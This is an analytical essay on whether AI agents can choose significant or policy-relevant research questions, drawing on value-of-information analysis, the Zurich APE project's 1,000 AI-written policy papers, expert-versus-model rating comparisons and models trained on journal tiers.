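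Solving a hard problem does take some judgement about questions. A long proof has many intermediate steps, and a mathematician or a model has to guess which of thousands of possible statements are worth trying to prove. The new results are good evidence that models can do this. However, an intermediate statement is worth proving if it helps to prove the final theorem. When there is no theorem to aim at, the model has to find some other reason to prefer one statement to another.

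People often also supply the reason a question is worth pursuing. Willison quotes a prompt from Anthropic's search for weaknesses in cryptography that reminded Claude "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a mathematician hopes that a collection of established, difficult problems will guide AI in directions that interest mathematicians. Models would hardly need such guidance if they reliably found those directions on their own.

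We have less evidence about what models do when they choose freely. In its first development run, Fujimura's agent picked the probability problem of how likely people are to share a birthday when some birthdays are more common than others. This is a neat exercise, but not one that researchers need solved. However, this was a single run, and an agent with better instructions might have done better.

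A more demanding test would start from one problem and see whether a model can find the important questions around it. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes an unnamed essay from October 2026, which predicts that OpenAI will claim an internal model has "research taste" because it can start from one problem in a mathematician's area, then find and exhaust all the related problems in that person's research programme. Even if this happened, the mathematician would have chosen the programme, and a model that solves every related problem doesn't have to decide which ones matter. We could judge its taste only if it had to pick three of them, or if it proposed a different programme that mathematicians then wanted to pursue.

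### Asking experts whether AI questions are interesting

Researchers can also show experts the questions that AI comes up with, instead of using famous problems. *After42* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Fujimura cites, examines whether an AI workflow can propose questions that experts in mathematics, statistics, theoretical computer science and physics find interesting. This is much closer to a test of choosing questions than a list of solved problems is, because nobody has established the importance of the questions in advance.

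A larger study of the same kind covers research ideas in many sciences. Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn built SciMuse, which combines a language model with a knowledge graph of 58 million papers to suggest ideas to individual researchers. More than 100 research group leaders rated over 4,400 of these ideas and found about a quarter interesting, according to Frontier's *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (2026).

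Whether a quarter is a lot depends on how many of a good colleague's suggestions the same people would find interesting. It is probably enough for someone who wants inspiration, since reading four ideas to find a good one takes a few minutes. But a research agent that works alone has to pick out the good quarter itself. An idea can also be interesting without being significant. A group leader may find an idea interesting because it connects two of their favourite subjects, even if very little depends on the answer.

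Experts may also find it harder to judge significance as AI solves more problems. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao warned of a "flattening of the difficulty profile" of a field. When people can give an AI questions of any difficulty, they lose their sense of how hard a question is and how much its answer might be worth, and the few far-reaching questions become harder to spot. Anthropic (2026) describes an essay about a related concern, that AI will take over the entry-level work in which researchers develop their intuition.

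Difficulty is an imperfect guide to significance, since many hard puzzles have little bearing on other mathematics. But when good mathematicians try and fail to solve a problem for forty years, their attempts often show how it connects to the rest of the subject. A problem that a model poses and solves within hours has no such history, so experts would have to judge its importance from the question and the proof alone.

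## Judging policy relevance

Judging policy relevance, unlike theoretical significance, requires some knowledge of a decision-maker's situation as well as of the subject.

### Topical questions and relevant ones

A research question is relevant to policy when its answer can affect a decision, though people often call a question relevant because its subject is in the news. Suppose a newspaper reveals that a city's tap water contains lead, and an agent proposes to study whether the council should replace the pipes. If the council signed a contract last month to replace every lead pipe, the answer comes too late. Now suppose the roads department has to order grit before winter and can choose between two mixtures. The question of which one melts ice faster won't make the news, but it is relevant because the department will buy the better mixture once it knows.

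A question is relevant to a decision only if the decision is still open, someone has the power to make it, and at least one possible answer would change what they do. A council has little use for a study of whether the legal limit for lead should be lower if only the national government can change the limit. It also has little use for a trial of test strips if it will hand them out whatever the trial finds. Fujimura's agent applies a similar test, and the APE tournament has a criterion for policy relevance, but in both, a language model judges relevance without asking the person who will make the decision.

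### What a study is worth

Health economists use value-of-information analysis to put a number on this. ISPOR's *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, a guide from a professional society for health economics, starts from the observation that decisions made under uncertainty may turn out badly, so evidence that reduces the uncertainty has a value. If $a$ is the action, $\theta$ the unknown truth and $U$ the benefit, a study that reveals the truth is worth

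$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\max_a U(a,\theta)\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[U(a,\theta)\big]$$

This is the expected benefit of deciding after learning the truth, minus the expected benefit of deciding now.

Suppose the council is considering a programme to fit water filters in old houses. The programme has a 40% chance of working, which would gain the city 10 million dollars after costs. Otherwise, it would lose 6 million. Without a study, the expected value of going ahead is $0.4\times10-0.6\times6=0.4$ million, slightly better than doing nothing. With a perfect study, the council would go ahead only if the programme works, and the expected value would be $0.4\times10=4$ million. The study is therefore worth 3.6 million, all from the 60% chance of avoiding a 6 million loss.

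Most studies are less informative than a perfect one. A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the programme works, is worth 2.08 million. One that is right only 52% of the time is worth nothing, because even after a bad result the council would do slightly better by going ahead. A perfect study is worth only 0.6 million if earlier evidence has already made success 90% likely.

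These figures assume that the council follows the evidence. If there is only a 20% chance that the council will act on the perfect study, and it otherwise goes ahead as planned, the study is worth $0.2\times3.6=0.72$ million and would be a bad investment if it cost a million. If the council has already fixed its decision, even a perfect study is worth nothing to that decision.

An agent can do this arithmetic instantly, but it still has to find or estimate the inputs. If the chance of action is 5% instead of 20%, the study is worth only 0.18 million. Human funders seem to find the method difficult too, since *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization?* notes that they don't routinely use such quantitative methods.

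The test can also be too strict. *on what research policymakers actually need* quotes a former official at the US Department of Commerce, who found three kinds of research most useful: new measures of the economy, broad literature reviews, and analyses that directly quantify or simulate a policy decision. Only the last kind clearly passes. A better measure of unemployment may improve hundreds of later decisions, but nobody could list them in advance. An agent that discards every question without a named decision might therefore discard the question of how to measure unemployment better.

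### The chance that anyone acts

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how often officials act on research. It follows up 73 randomised trials that US city departments ran between 2015 and 2019. The trials tested small changes to how cities communicate with residents, such as rewording a letter. In 27% of cases, the department later used a version it had tested.

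The formula needs the chance that the answer changes the decision, so the 27% adoption rate is the wrong number to use. Departments adopted 30% of the changes that had a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that had no benefit or did harm, which suggests that the answer rarely changed the decision. With only 73 trials, the true difference could be zero or considerably larger than five percentage points.

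Whether the city already sent the letter was a much better predictor of adoption. Departments adopted 67% of the changes to existing communications, compared with 12% of the new communications. DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is inertia, since a change to an existing letter is easily carried over into the next year's mailing. The 118 researchers and practitioners who forecast these results expected a much smaller gap, 41% against 30%. An AI judge that agreed perfectly with such experts would also underestimate the gap. These were all minor changes to communications, though, so the percentages may not apply to something as large as a filter programme.

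### What an agent can't read

To estimate the value of a study, an agent needs to know a lot about the people who will use it, and only some of this is usually public:

| What the agent needs to know | Often published | Rarely published |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Election dates, budget calendars | When officials will actually make up their minds |
| Budget | The approved budget | Which money a department could still move |
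| Legal room | Laws and court rulings | How much legal risk the city's lawyers would accept |
| What officials already believe | Speeches, minutes of meetings | Private doubts, and which result would change their minds |

Research papers contain little of this information. *What makes research adoptable at scale?* (Spohn, Linos and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's People Lab, measured how much they contain. The researchers collected 15,995 documents from 27 research organisations and clearinghouses (collections of evidence about policies) and had GPT-4o record what each document reported. They then scored each document from 0 to 1 on nine kinds of information. Political context, for example, covers eight items, such as public support and media coverage, so a document that reports two scores 0.25.

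The table shows the average for single documents, and the average for 142 effective combinations of a programme and an outcome when all the documents on the same programme count together:

| Information | Single documents | Effective programmes, documents combined |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| How to implement the programme | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Political context | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Legal context | 0.05 | 0.16 |
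| Differences between groups of people | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Long-term outcomes | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Location | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Year | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Programme design | 0.78 | >0.99 |
| Average of all nine | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Combining documents provides much more information about costs and long-term outcomes, and an AI agent can do this much faster than a busy official. Part of the increase, however, is due to documents about effective programmes containing more information to begin with. Political and legal information remains scarce even after combining, and it describes the city that ran the trial, which may have a different mayor, budget and laws from the city making the decision.

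Spohn and colleagues call the average an "adoptability score", but it measures only whether the information is available. They haven't shown that governments adopt high-scoring programmes more often. GPT-4o's coding may also contain errors, and the software often failed to group similar programmes together, which would make the combined scores too low.

They count a programme as effective for an outcome only if at least two credible studies have tested it and most of them found the desired effect. An automated first pass found 115 such pairs of programme and outcome. If one credible study were enough, there would be 1,421. For many of the programmes with only one credible study, the most useful next question is probably whether the result holds up somewhere else. An agent that applied a strict novelty check would discard that question because somebody has already asked it.

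UK government departments can publish "areas of research interest", which tell researchers what a department wants to know, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank. The Department for Education and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero both published such lists in 2025. An agent that starts from one of these lists can pick a question that somebody in government wants answered, but it still has to find out what the department would do with each possible answer and whether the list is still current. The Institute for Government also reports that universities still struggle to get evidence to decision-makers at the right time, so human researchers haven't solved the problem of timing either.

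### Counting citations in policy documents

The most common measure of whether research has influenced policy is the number of policy documents that cite it. Much of the data comes from Overton, a company that indexes documents from governments, think tanks and international organisations. Overton puts the share of papers cited in any policy document at under 6%. By field, the share ranges from 47% in development studies to 0.1% in drama and theatre.

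Policy citations also take years to appear. *Sci2Pol* (2025) summarises an analysis of 18.3 million publications in which policy documents had cited 6.47% of those from 2010 but only 0.78% of those from 2019. Citation counts are therefore almost useless for judging the policy relevance of a question that an agent chose last month.

A bigger problem is that citation counts depend on who does the citing. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.5 million documents in Overton's database. Only 4.7% of government documents cited any research that the database could detect, compared with 31.0% of think tank documents. A study can therefore collect many citations from think tanks without any official having read it. The United States produced 40% of the documents, and English-language documents contained 83% of the references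 to research. The software that finds references works best on Western citation styles, so it probably misses much of the research that Japanese and Chinese local governments use. Documents about law and politics also cite less research than those about health or the economy.

Even an accurate count of policy citations doesn't show that a study changed a decision. An official may add a reference to support a choice made months earlier, and a council may drop a bad programme because of a study without producing any document that cites it. *From Evidence to Impact*, which examines how policy documents use citations, finds that token citations are associated with a study's scientific impact, so famous papers may collect policy citations partly because they are already well known.

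These measures can still serve as a rough target for an AI judge. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) had three models rate 107,615 biotechnology papers and compared the ratings with how often patents cited each paper. The models picked out highly cited papers better than random selection. But the papers date from 1980 to 2015, so the models may have learned from later texts which ones led to products. Patents also reflect what companies find useful, which can differ a lot from what a health ministry needs.

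### Asking practitioners

Asking decision-makers seems like an obvious improvement. For *What policymakers want*, a companion study to the People Lab report, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 US local government employees pairs of invented programmes in housing, criminal justice or employee wellbeing. They randomly varied 15 features of each programme and its evaluation, and asked which programme, if either, the participant would recommend.

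A large effect made a recommendation 28 percentage points more likely than no effect did. Favourable political conditions added 8.9 points compared with unfavourable ones, and being able to build on existing processes added 5.4. The quality of the evidence hardly mattered. A randomised experiment added only 2.2 points over a focus group, a difference that could be due to chance, and increasing the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2. Participants also thought studies with large effects had better methods, although the methods were assigned at random.

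The wording of the result also affected participants' recommendations. In the housing scenario, a fall in the eviction rate from 6% to 5.7% can be described as a drop of 0.3 percentage points, a tenth of a standard deviation, or 5%. Participants were over 10 points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when the effect was described as a percentage change than when it was given in percentage points or standard deviations.

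If practitioners rate research questions in the same way, a question that suggests a large benefit will get a high rating even if the proposed study couldn't detect one. Practitioners' knowledge of politics and existing processes is valuable because an agent can't easily get it elsewhere, but someone else would have to check the methods.

Participants' recommendations also differ from what city departments did in the follow-up of 73 trials, where effect size didn't predict adoption. A real department has to change its routine to adopt a programme, whereas participants could recommend an invented one without changing anything. The sample may be unusual too, since only 0.7% of the people invited took part and about 72% of participants leaned towards the Democrats.

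### GPT-5 Pro and paid experts

The most direct comparison of human and machine judgements of practical relevance uses finished papers. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers, mainly in economics and social science, and publishes the results. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares the experts' ratings of 45 papers with ratings from GPT-5 Pro, which was given the same instructions. Each paper had about two expert ratings on average. The experts and the model scored each paper from 0 to 100 on seven criteria, relative to recent serious research in the same area. The model wrote a summary of about 1,000 words before scoring and cost about a dollar per paper.

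Klotzbücher and colleagues used two measures of agreement. Rank correlation is 1 if two judges put the papers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Krippendorff's alpha, which they report in Appendix A for 33 of the papers, is 1 for identical scores and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Unlike rank correlation, alpha is lower when a judge gets the order right but scores every paper too high.

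| Criterion | Rank correlation, expert and expert | Rank correlation, GPT-5 Pro and expert average | Alpha, experts | Alpha, GPT-5 Pro and expert average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Advancing knowledge and practice | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.47 | −0.12 |
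| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.27 | −0.07 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

GPT-5 Pro's ratings of relevance to global priorities have a rank correlation of 0.43 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.13 between experts. Part of this gap arises because the model is compared with an average of about two experts, which is less noisy than a single expert's rating. When Klotzbücher and colleagues correct for this on the overall rating, the model's correlation falls from 0.52 to 0.44, almost the same as the 0.43 between experts. The same correction would lower the model's correlation on relevance to about 0.33, still well above the 0.13 between experts.

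Alpha gives the opposite result, at 0.41 for the experts and 0.25 for the model. One likely reason is that GPT-5 Pro rated relevance about 6 points higher than the experts did, which lowers alpha but doesn't affect the ranking. For an agent that only has to choose the best of several questions, the order matters more than the scores, so rank correlation is probably the better guide here. But with only about 37 papers, a correlation of 0.13 between experts is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.4. The model's relevance ratings seem to contain some information, but the study doesn't establish that they are as good as a second expert's.

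The result for advancing knowledge and practice is more consistent, since GPT-5 Pro does better than a second expert on both measures. The Unjournal's instructions for this criterion put less weight on originality and more on practical value than a typical journal would. But the experts agreed very little on this criterion, so the model had a low standard to beat.

The comparison also provides little evidence about how well agents choose questions. The Unjournal had already selected these papers as likely to matter, so the judges didn't have to tell useful questions from useless ones. The relevance criterion also covers more than the topic. It includes whether a paper reports costs and benefits and whether decision-makers could understand it, which can't be judged when an agent is still choosing a question. Finally, the experts were evaluating the research on behalf of policymakers, and policymakers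 themselves might have rated it differently.

### Officials and AI-generated questions

No published study seems to have asked officials to rate AI-generated research questions. The nearest work concerns summaries of existing evidence, where AI helps answer questions that people have already asked. Avis et al. (2026) tried three kinds of AI tools on 19 evidence products for a British programme on development and diplomacy, and found the tools promising for early-stage research but limited on complex questions. *GenAI* describes an experiment on whether Italian policymakers want AI involved in evidence syntheses.

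Researchers could study AI-generated questions inexpensively by finding officials who face a real decision, asking what they plan to do, and then asking what they would do after each possible answer to a question. They could mix in questions from human researchers without revealing which were which. If an official would do the same thing after every answer, the question isn't relevant to that decision, even if the official finds it fascinating. The researchers would also have to return a year later, because officials may not use evidence the way they expect to.

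## A thousand policy papers on questions chosen by AI

Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), a project at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab, has probably produced the largest collection of policy studies by AI agents that choose their own questions. Between January and April 2026, its agents wrote 1,000 papers on the effects of real policies, such as taxes, subsidies and laws. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, argue that evaluations produced at this scale could give policymaking a much firmer basis in evidence if the papers are reliable. Most of the evidence on the papers' quality comes from other AI models.

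### How the agents find a question

In the project's early months, people made some of the choices. *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), a blog post from February, lists the settings a user gave for each paper, including the policy area, the method for estimating effects, modern or historical data, and how much risk to take. Someone who asks for housing policy and a particular method rules out most possible questions without choosing the exact one.

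*Project APE*, a summary of the lab's methodology page, describes how the system worked in April. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the ideas, and models from other companies helped rank them. The agent then downloaded data, ran the analysis and wrote the paper. If the data weren't available, it had to switch to another question, because it wasn't allowed to make up numbers. Each paper went through six stages of review and revision, including simulated referee reports.

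The rule about data is sensible, but it limits which questions APE's agents can ask. They use only data that a program can fetch from public sources, and Zampa notes that nobody collects any by hand. If a city keeps its lead tests only on paper, the agents can't study them, even if the city badly needs to know whether its water policy works. Policies that nobody has evaluated probably often have poor records, so the agents may miss many of the gaps that the lab wants to fill.

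The lab publishes the results of the idea stage along with the papers, so other researchers could check whether the ranking kept the better questions. That would be the most direct test of the agents' judgement, but the main evaluations so far have assessed the finished papers.

### Matches against published papers

APE compares its papers with 43 recent ones from two leading journals, the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. The judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, reads two complete papers and picks a winner on five criteria. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) lists these as identification strategy (how the study separates cause from coincidence), novelty, policy relevance, execution and scope. The lab chose a judge from a different company than the model that writes the papers, to keep it from favoring its own writing. The judge sees each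 pair in both orders, and if its verdicts conflict, the match is a tie. The TrueSkill rating system then turns the results into a ranking.

Human papers win 82.9% of their matches against AI papers, and the other 17.1% includes ties as well as AI wins. In February, the AI papers' win rate was 3.5%, but the project had 264 papers then and used an earlier judge, so the difference doesn't show that the agents improved. Zampa puts the average Elo rating at 1743 for human papers and 1263 for AI papers.

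These results don't show whether the AI papers lost because of their questions. The judge explains each verdict but gives no separate marks for the five criteria, so there is no win rate for policy relevance. In one explanation that Li quotes, the judge praises a paper for its research design and its records of every property sale in France. Both are strengths of the study, but they reveal little about whether the question was worth asking.

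### Separating ideas from execution

Li tried to find out whether the AI papers do worse because of their ideas or because of how the agents carried them out. The sample had 912 AI papers and 41 of the 43 human papers, since Li couldn't get access to the other two. A language model read each paper's abstract and introduction and wrote a paragraph of 120 to 150 words covering the phenomenon, the gap in existing knowledge, the question, the approach and the claimed contribution, but not the results.

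Two models that Li and two colleagues had trained on publication outcomes then estimated, from the paragraphs, the probability that each idea was "exceptional", meaning good enough for the most prestigious economics journals. Human ideas averaged 47.1% and AI ideas 16.5%, an effect size of 2.23. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read the full papers and scored their execution from 1 to 5. Human papers averaged 4.38 and AI papers 3.84, an effect size of 0.90. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen human paper would outscore a randomly chosen AI paper about 94% of the time on ideas and 74% of the time on execution.

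The execution marks combine six aspects:

| Aspect of execution | AI papers | Human papers | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining why the effect occurs and where else it would hold | 3.32 | 4.20 | 1.43 |
| Data quality | 4.03 | 4.85 | 1.05 |
| Identification strategy | 3.69 | 4.41 | 0.81 |
| Statistical methods | 3.71 | 4.24 | 0.74 |
| Writing and presentation | 4.58 | 4.88 | 0.55 |
| Robustness checks | 3.91 | 3.98 | 0.08 |

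The agents did about as well as economists at robustness checks, which repeat the analysis with different assumptions. They did worst at explaining why a policy had its effect. A council that wants to copy another city's programme needs to know why it succeeded there and whether the same reasons apply at home.

Only 7 AI papers, or 0.8%, beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. One would expect only about a quarter of the human papers to do so, because the two scores are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.098.

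Difference-in-differences is the method used in 74% of the AI papers and 24% of the human papers. It estimates a policy's effect by comparing how much an outcome changed in places that adopted the policy and in places that didn't. Li suspects that relying on one method also narrows the choice of questions. An agent that uses difference-in-differences has to look for policies that some places adopted and others didn't. It would be unlikely to ask why families ignore a warning about lead, since there may be no policy change it could use to answer the question.

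The agents' taste is a plausible cause, but not the only possible one. Li notes that APE searches for natural experiments and sudden policy changes, which often suit this method. In February, users could also choose the method themselves. And 10% of the human papers report randomised trials, which an agent that only downloads existing data can't run.

### Where the 71% comes from

Li concludes that ideas account for about 71% of the quality gap and execution for 29%. The Economist also reported in November that the difference was mostly in ideas. The calculation behind the 71% is very simple:

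$$\frac{2.23}{2.23+0.90}\approx 0.71$$

This figure is one effect size divided by the sum of both, though Li calls it a variance decomposition. Variances are based on squares, and squaring both effect sizes first would give 86%. Neither figure measures how much better the AI papers would do in the tournament if their ideas were as good as the human ones.

Other results in the same study make ideas look less dominant. The execution score correlates with a paper's tournament rank at 0.398, and the idea score at only 0.216. Multiplying each effect size by its correlation gives 0.48 for ideas and 0.36 for execution, which lowers the share for ideas to 57%. This rough calculation probably overstates the importance of execution, because the same model scored the execution and judged the matches.

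The idea score also had an advantage over the execution score, because Li averaged two models' ratings of ideas but used only one model for execution. Random errors in a score increase the spread within each group, which makes the effect size smaller, and averaging cancels some of these errors. This is a more likely explanation than Li's, a compressed scale, for why the average had a larger effect size than either model alone. Compressing a scale shrinks the difference between groups and the spread within them equally, so it can't change Cohen's d.

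### Whether the raters could have been fair

A more serious problem is that the idea raters had learned to predict how prestigious a journal would publish an idea, and all the human papers came from prestigious journals, so it is unsurprising that the raters preferred them. The raters had learned mainly from management journals, so they weren't simply recognising familiar kinds of economics papers. But they may still have learned to recognise how successful authors present a question, especially since the summaries had to keep the authors' own terms where possible.

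The raters' labels also shouldn't be taken literally. The rater that Li describes as the better calibrated of the two put 30 of the 41 human papers in its top tier, though only 9 came from a journal in that tier. It also put about 209 of the AI papers there.

Like Hall and Myers's test of proposals on American politics, Li's study compares selected human papers with nearly everything the AI wrote. If the AI scores follow a bell curve, the 41 highest of the 912 would average about 2.1 standard deviations above the AI mean, almost as high as the human papers at 2.23. Selection could therefore explain a large part of the gap, although choosing the top 41 by the raters' own scores is the most favourable selection possible, and Li found that AI ideas rarely reached the human median.

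Li could have tested for both problems by also rating ideas from papers that the same journals rejected. If those ideas scored about as low as the AI ideas, the raters would mostly be separating successful papers from unsuccessful ones. If they scored much higher, the case for a real human advantage would be considerably stronger.

### Originality and usefulness in one score

This rating wouldn't show whether the agents' questions are relevant to policy, even if it were perfectly fair, because raters consider originality and usefulness together and choose one of four labels. "Exceptional" requires both. "Strong" requires a clear contribution on one and an adequate one on the other, so a highly original but moderately useful idea gets the same label as a very useful but moderately original one. Usefulness itself includes advances in economic theory as well as help for policymakers.

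The labels also suit APE's purpose badly. An idea that applies an established method to a slightly new setting should get "fair", the second lowest label, and one that repeats a well-known result should get "limited", the lowest. But if the problem is that most policies have never been properly evaluated, the remedy is to apply established methods to one policy after another. A competent study of one city's water filters could save that city millions and still get a "fair". So although the low scores are good evidence that the agents' ideas don't resemble those in leading journals, they are weak evidence that the answers would be useless to a government.

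The raters also score the question and the approach together. If they have learned that another difference-in-differences study is unlikely to get into a top journal, they may give a good question a low score because of its method. Li's study therefore can't separate the choice of question from the choice of research design. The identification strategy also counts towards the execution score.

### Checking the papers for errors

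The lab originally planned to have people evaluate the first 1,000 papers, but reviewing them all would have cost too much. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott therefore looked for AI models that could find the errors. To test how reliable these models were, they catalogued errors that can occur in policy evaluations and measured recall, the share of true errors that a model finds. Early reasoning models, about eighteen months before the study, found around 30%. By February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

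The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error. Recall falls when a paper contains several, and the checkers' stated confidence is too unreliable to show when a person should take over. Precision, the share of a checker's objections that are correct, also matters, because a checker could reach perfect recall by objecting to every sentence. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested precision with an earlier model than the one that reached 99% recall.

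They think that anything that can be verified should be. In their example, a paper reports using US Census Bureau data and a particular kind of regression, and finding an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A good checker should catch any of these claims that are false, but checking them cannot establish that the policy was worth studying.

The automated check found errors in all 1,000 papers and at least one severe error in 842, according to The Economist, quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026). Some of the severe errors invalidated a paper's main result. For comparison, The Economist asked Refine, a company that checks research, to examine 100 random papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. Refine used several AI models and a brief human check for serious errors. It flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but only one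 paper in ten had a grave error.

The Economist warns that the two checks aren't directly comparable, because they used different checkers and may have defined a serious error differently. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) shows how much the definition can matter. Its AI workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of 4,452 published economics articles or their appendices (78%). A discrepancy could be trivial, so this doesn't mean that most published articles are wrong. But with a rate that high, "none was free of errors" isn't very damning by itself, and the 842 papers with severe errors are much more worrying.

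They also cast doubt on the claim that ideas are the main bottleneck. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gave the AI papers 3.84 out of 5 for execution, although most of them apparently contained a severe error. It may have rewarded papers for describing careful work while missing their errors. If papers' proneness to error follows a bell curve, and those above some threshold contain a severe error, rates of 84% and 10% would put the two groups about 2.3 standard deviations apart, roughly the same as Li's gap in ideas. This figure isn't reliable, since it compares two different checks, but the true gap in execution could easily be much larger than 0.90.

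All the APE papers predate the current models, and newer agents would probably make fewer errors. The Economist also describes a study by Benjamin Kohler and colleagues in which AI reproduced 48 social science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. The AI and the original authors caused roughly equal shares of the discrepancies, but with better models, more of them were due to the authors. It is less clear whether the questions have improved as much. In Hall and Myers's test, even the 2026 models mostly lost on the value of the question.

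### Paperwright

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, built a similar system in August 2026. Furman explains in *AI-Generated Economics Papers* that someone types a topic, often a single line, and nobody intervenes after that. Claude finds a question, reads the literature, gathers data and writes the paper. It records its analysis plan before it sees the results, sends the draft to simulated referees and checks every number against its source. Furman presents the papers as experiments that nobody has verified and that don't represent his views.

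The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026) reports that one morning in November, Furman asked the system how the increase in Britain's minimum wage had affected jobs, incomes and poverty. Three hours later, it had produced a 90-page paper. Furman's request already named the policy and the outcomes to study, so the system only had to make the question more precise.

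Furman has posted five papers, some with the full prompts, and at least two of those prompts leave the system even less to choose. One contains the research question, which is whether a county's first data centre raises electricity prices, along with the source of the price data, the statistical methods, and a suggestion to use air permits to date the openings. The paper found no detectable change in household prices in the six years after a data centre opened. This could help a county decide whether to approve one, but the finding's relevance came from the question in the prompt.

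The other prompt is about whether it matters who buys new US government debt. It describes what earlier studies had left open and proposes a test based on surprises in the Treasury's announcements. The system found that this test couldn't work, because investors already know what to expect from the Treasury's guidance, and the paper reports this openly. Finding a flaw in a research design it was given is a valuable skill for an agent that chooses its own questions, but it doesn't show whether Paperwright can find a good question. Testing that would require starting from a topic as broad as "electricity".

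## Training models on records of what researchers valued

Li rated APE's ideas with models trained on records of which journals published which papers. Other researchers have trained models on citations or experimental results. Such records are far easier to collect than expert ratings. Baig and colleagues needed ten safety researchers and several rounds of filtering to get 92 usable pairs of proposals, while a citation database can supply hundreds of thousands of pairs.

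Developers start with past papers and label each with a proxy for how much researchers valued it, such as its citation count or the standing of the journal that accepted it. They then reduce each paper to its idea by removing the results, authors and journal, because an agent still choosing a question has none of these. Next, they train a model to predict the label from the idea. An agent can use the trained model to rank new ideas, and developers can use its predictions as the reward when training another model to generate ideas.

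If the label shows which of two ideas did better, the standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every idea $i$ a score $r_i$, and the probability that idea $i$ beats idea $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Suppose a model scores a study of lead test strips at 1.2 and a study of water filters at 0.4. The gap of 0.8 means the model gives the test strip study a 69% chance of having more citations. If the record shows that it did, the training penalty is $-\ln 0.69$, or 0.37. If the filter study had more, the penalty is $-\ln 0.31$, or 1.17, and training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where a gap of 0.8 is about 139 points. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the scores can rank the ideas on a list but can't show whether any of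 them is good.

Some systems leave out the scores. Their models read both ideas and name a winner, or put each idea into a category.

### Journals as the label

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models in eight fields, from psychology to public administration. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". The models read a short pitch for each article and predicted the tier of the journal that published it. They learned from about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches per field. Training three models in every field took only about $80 in fees and 72 hours on a graphics processor in total. The test articles all appeared after June 2025, in equal numbers from each tier, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

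The best trained model scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. Without this training, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 34% across the fields and GPT-5.5 averaged 31%. In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers:

| Judge of the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| 11 leading models, average | 31.1% |
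| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Experts, individually | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best untrained model | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, the best trained model | 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out ties, and the experts tied on 31 of the 120 pitches. The table also counts experts as wrong if they thought an idea was dull but a top journal had published it, so it shows who best predicts journals' decisions, which isn't quite the same as who has the best judgement.

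The trained models' lead is much smaller when the task is to pick the better of two pitches. A trained GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 78.7% for GPT-5.2 and 76.0% for GPT-4.1 before training. The untrained models did badly at sorting pitches into four tiers partly because they rated pitches too highly or put nearly all of them in the same tier. Six of the 11 never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. Much of what the models learned from training was probably where the boundaries between tiers lie, which an agent doesn't need to know to choose the best question on a list.

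The trained models' confidence was also informative. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.09 for a trained GPT-4.1-nano and 0.63 for GPT-5.5. On the tenth of pitches where the trained models were most confident, they were right 94.6% of the time on average, though that is only 20 pitches in most fields. But Qwen3-4B, the most accurate model in management, had a gap of 0.36 in that field. The models' confidence is also about whether a top journal would publish an idea, which is not the same as whether the question deserves an answer.

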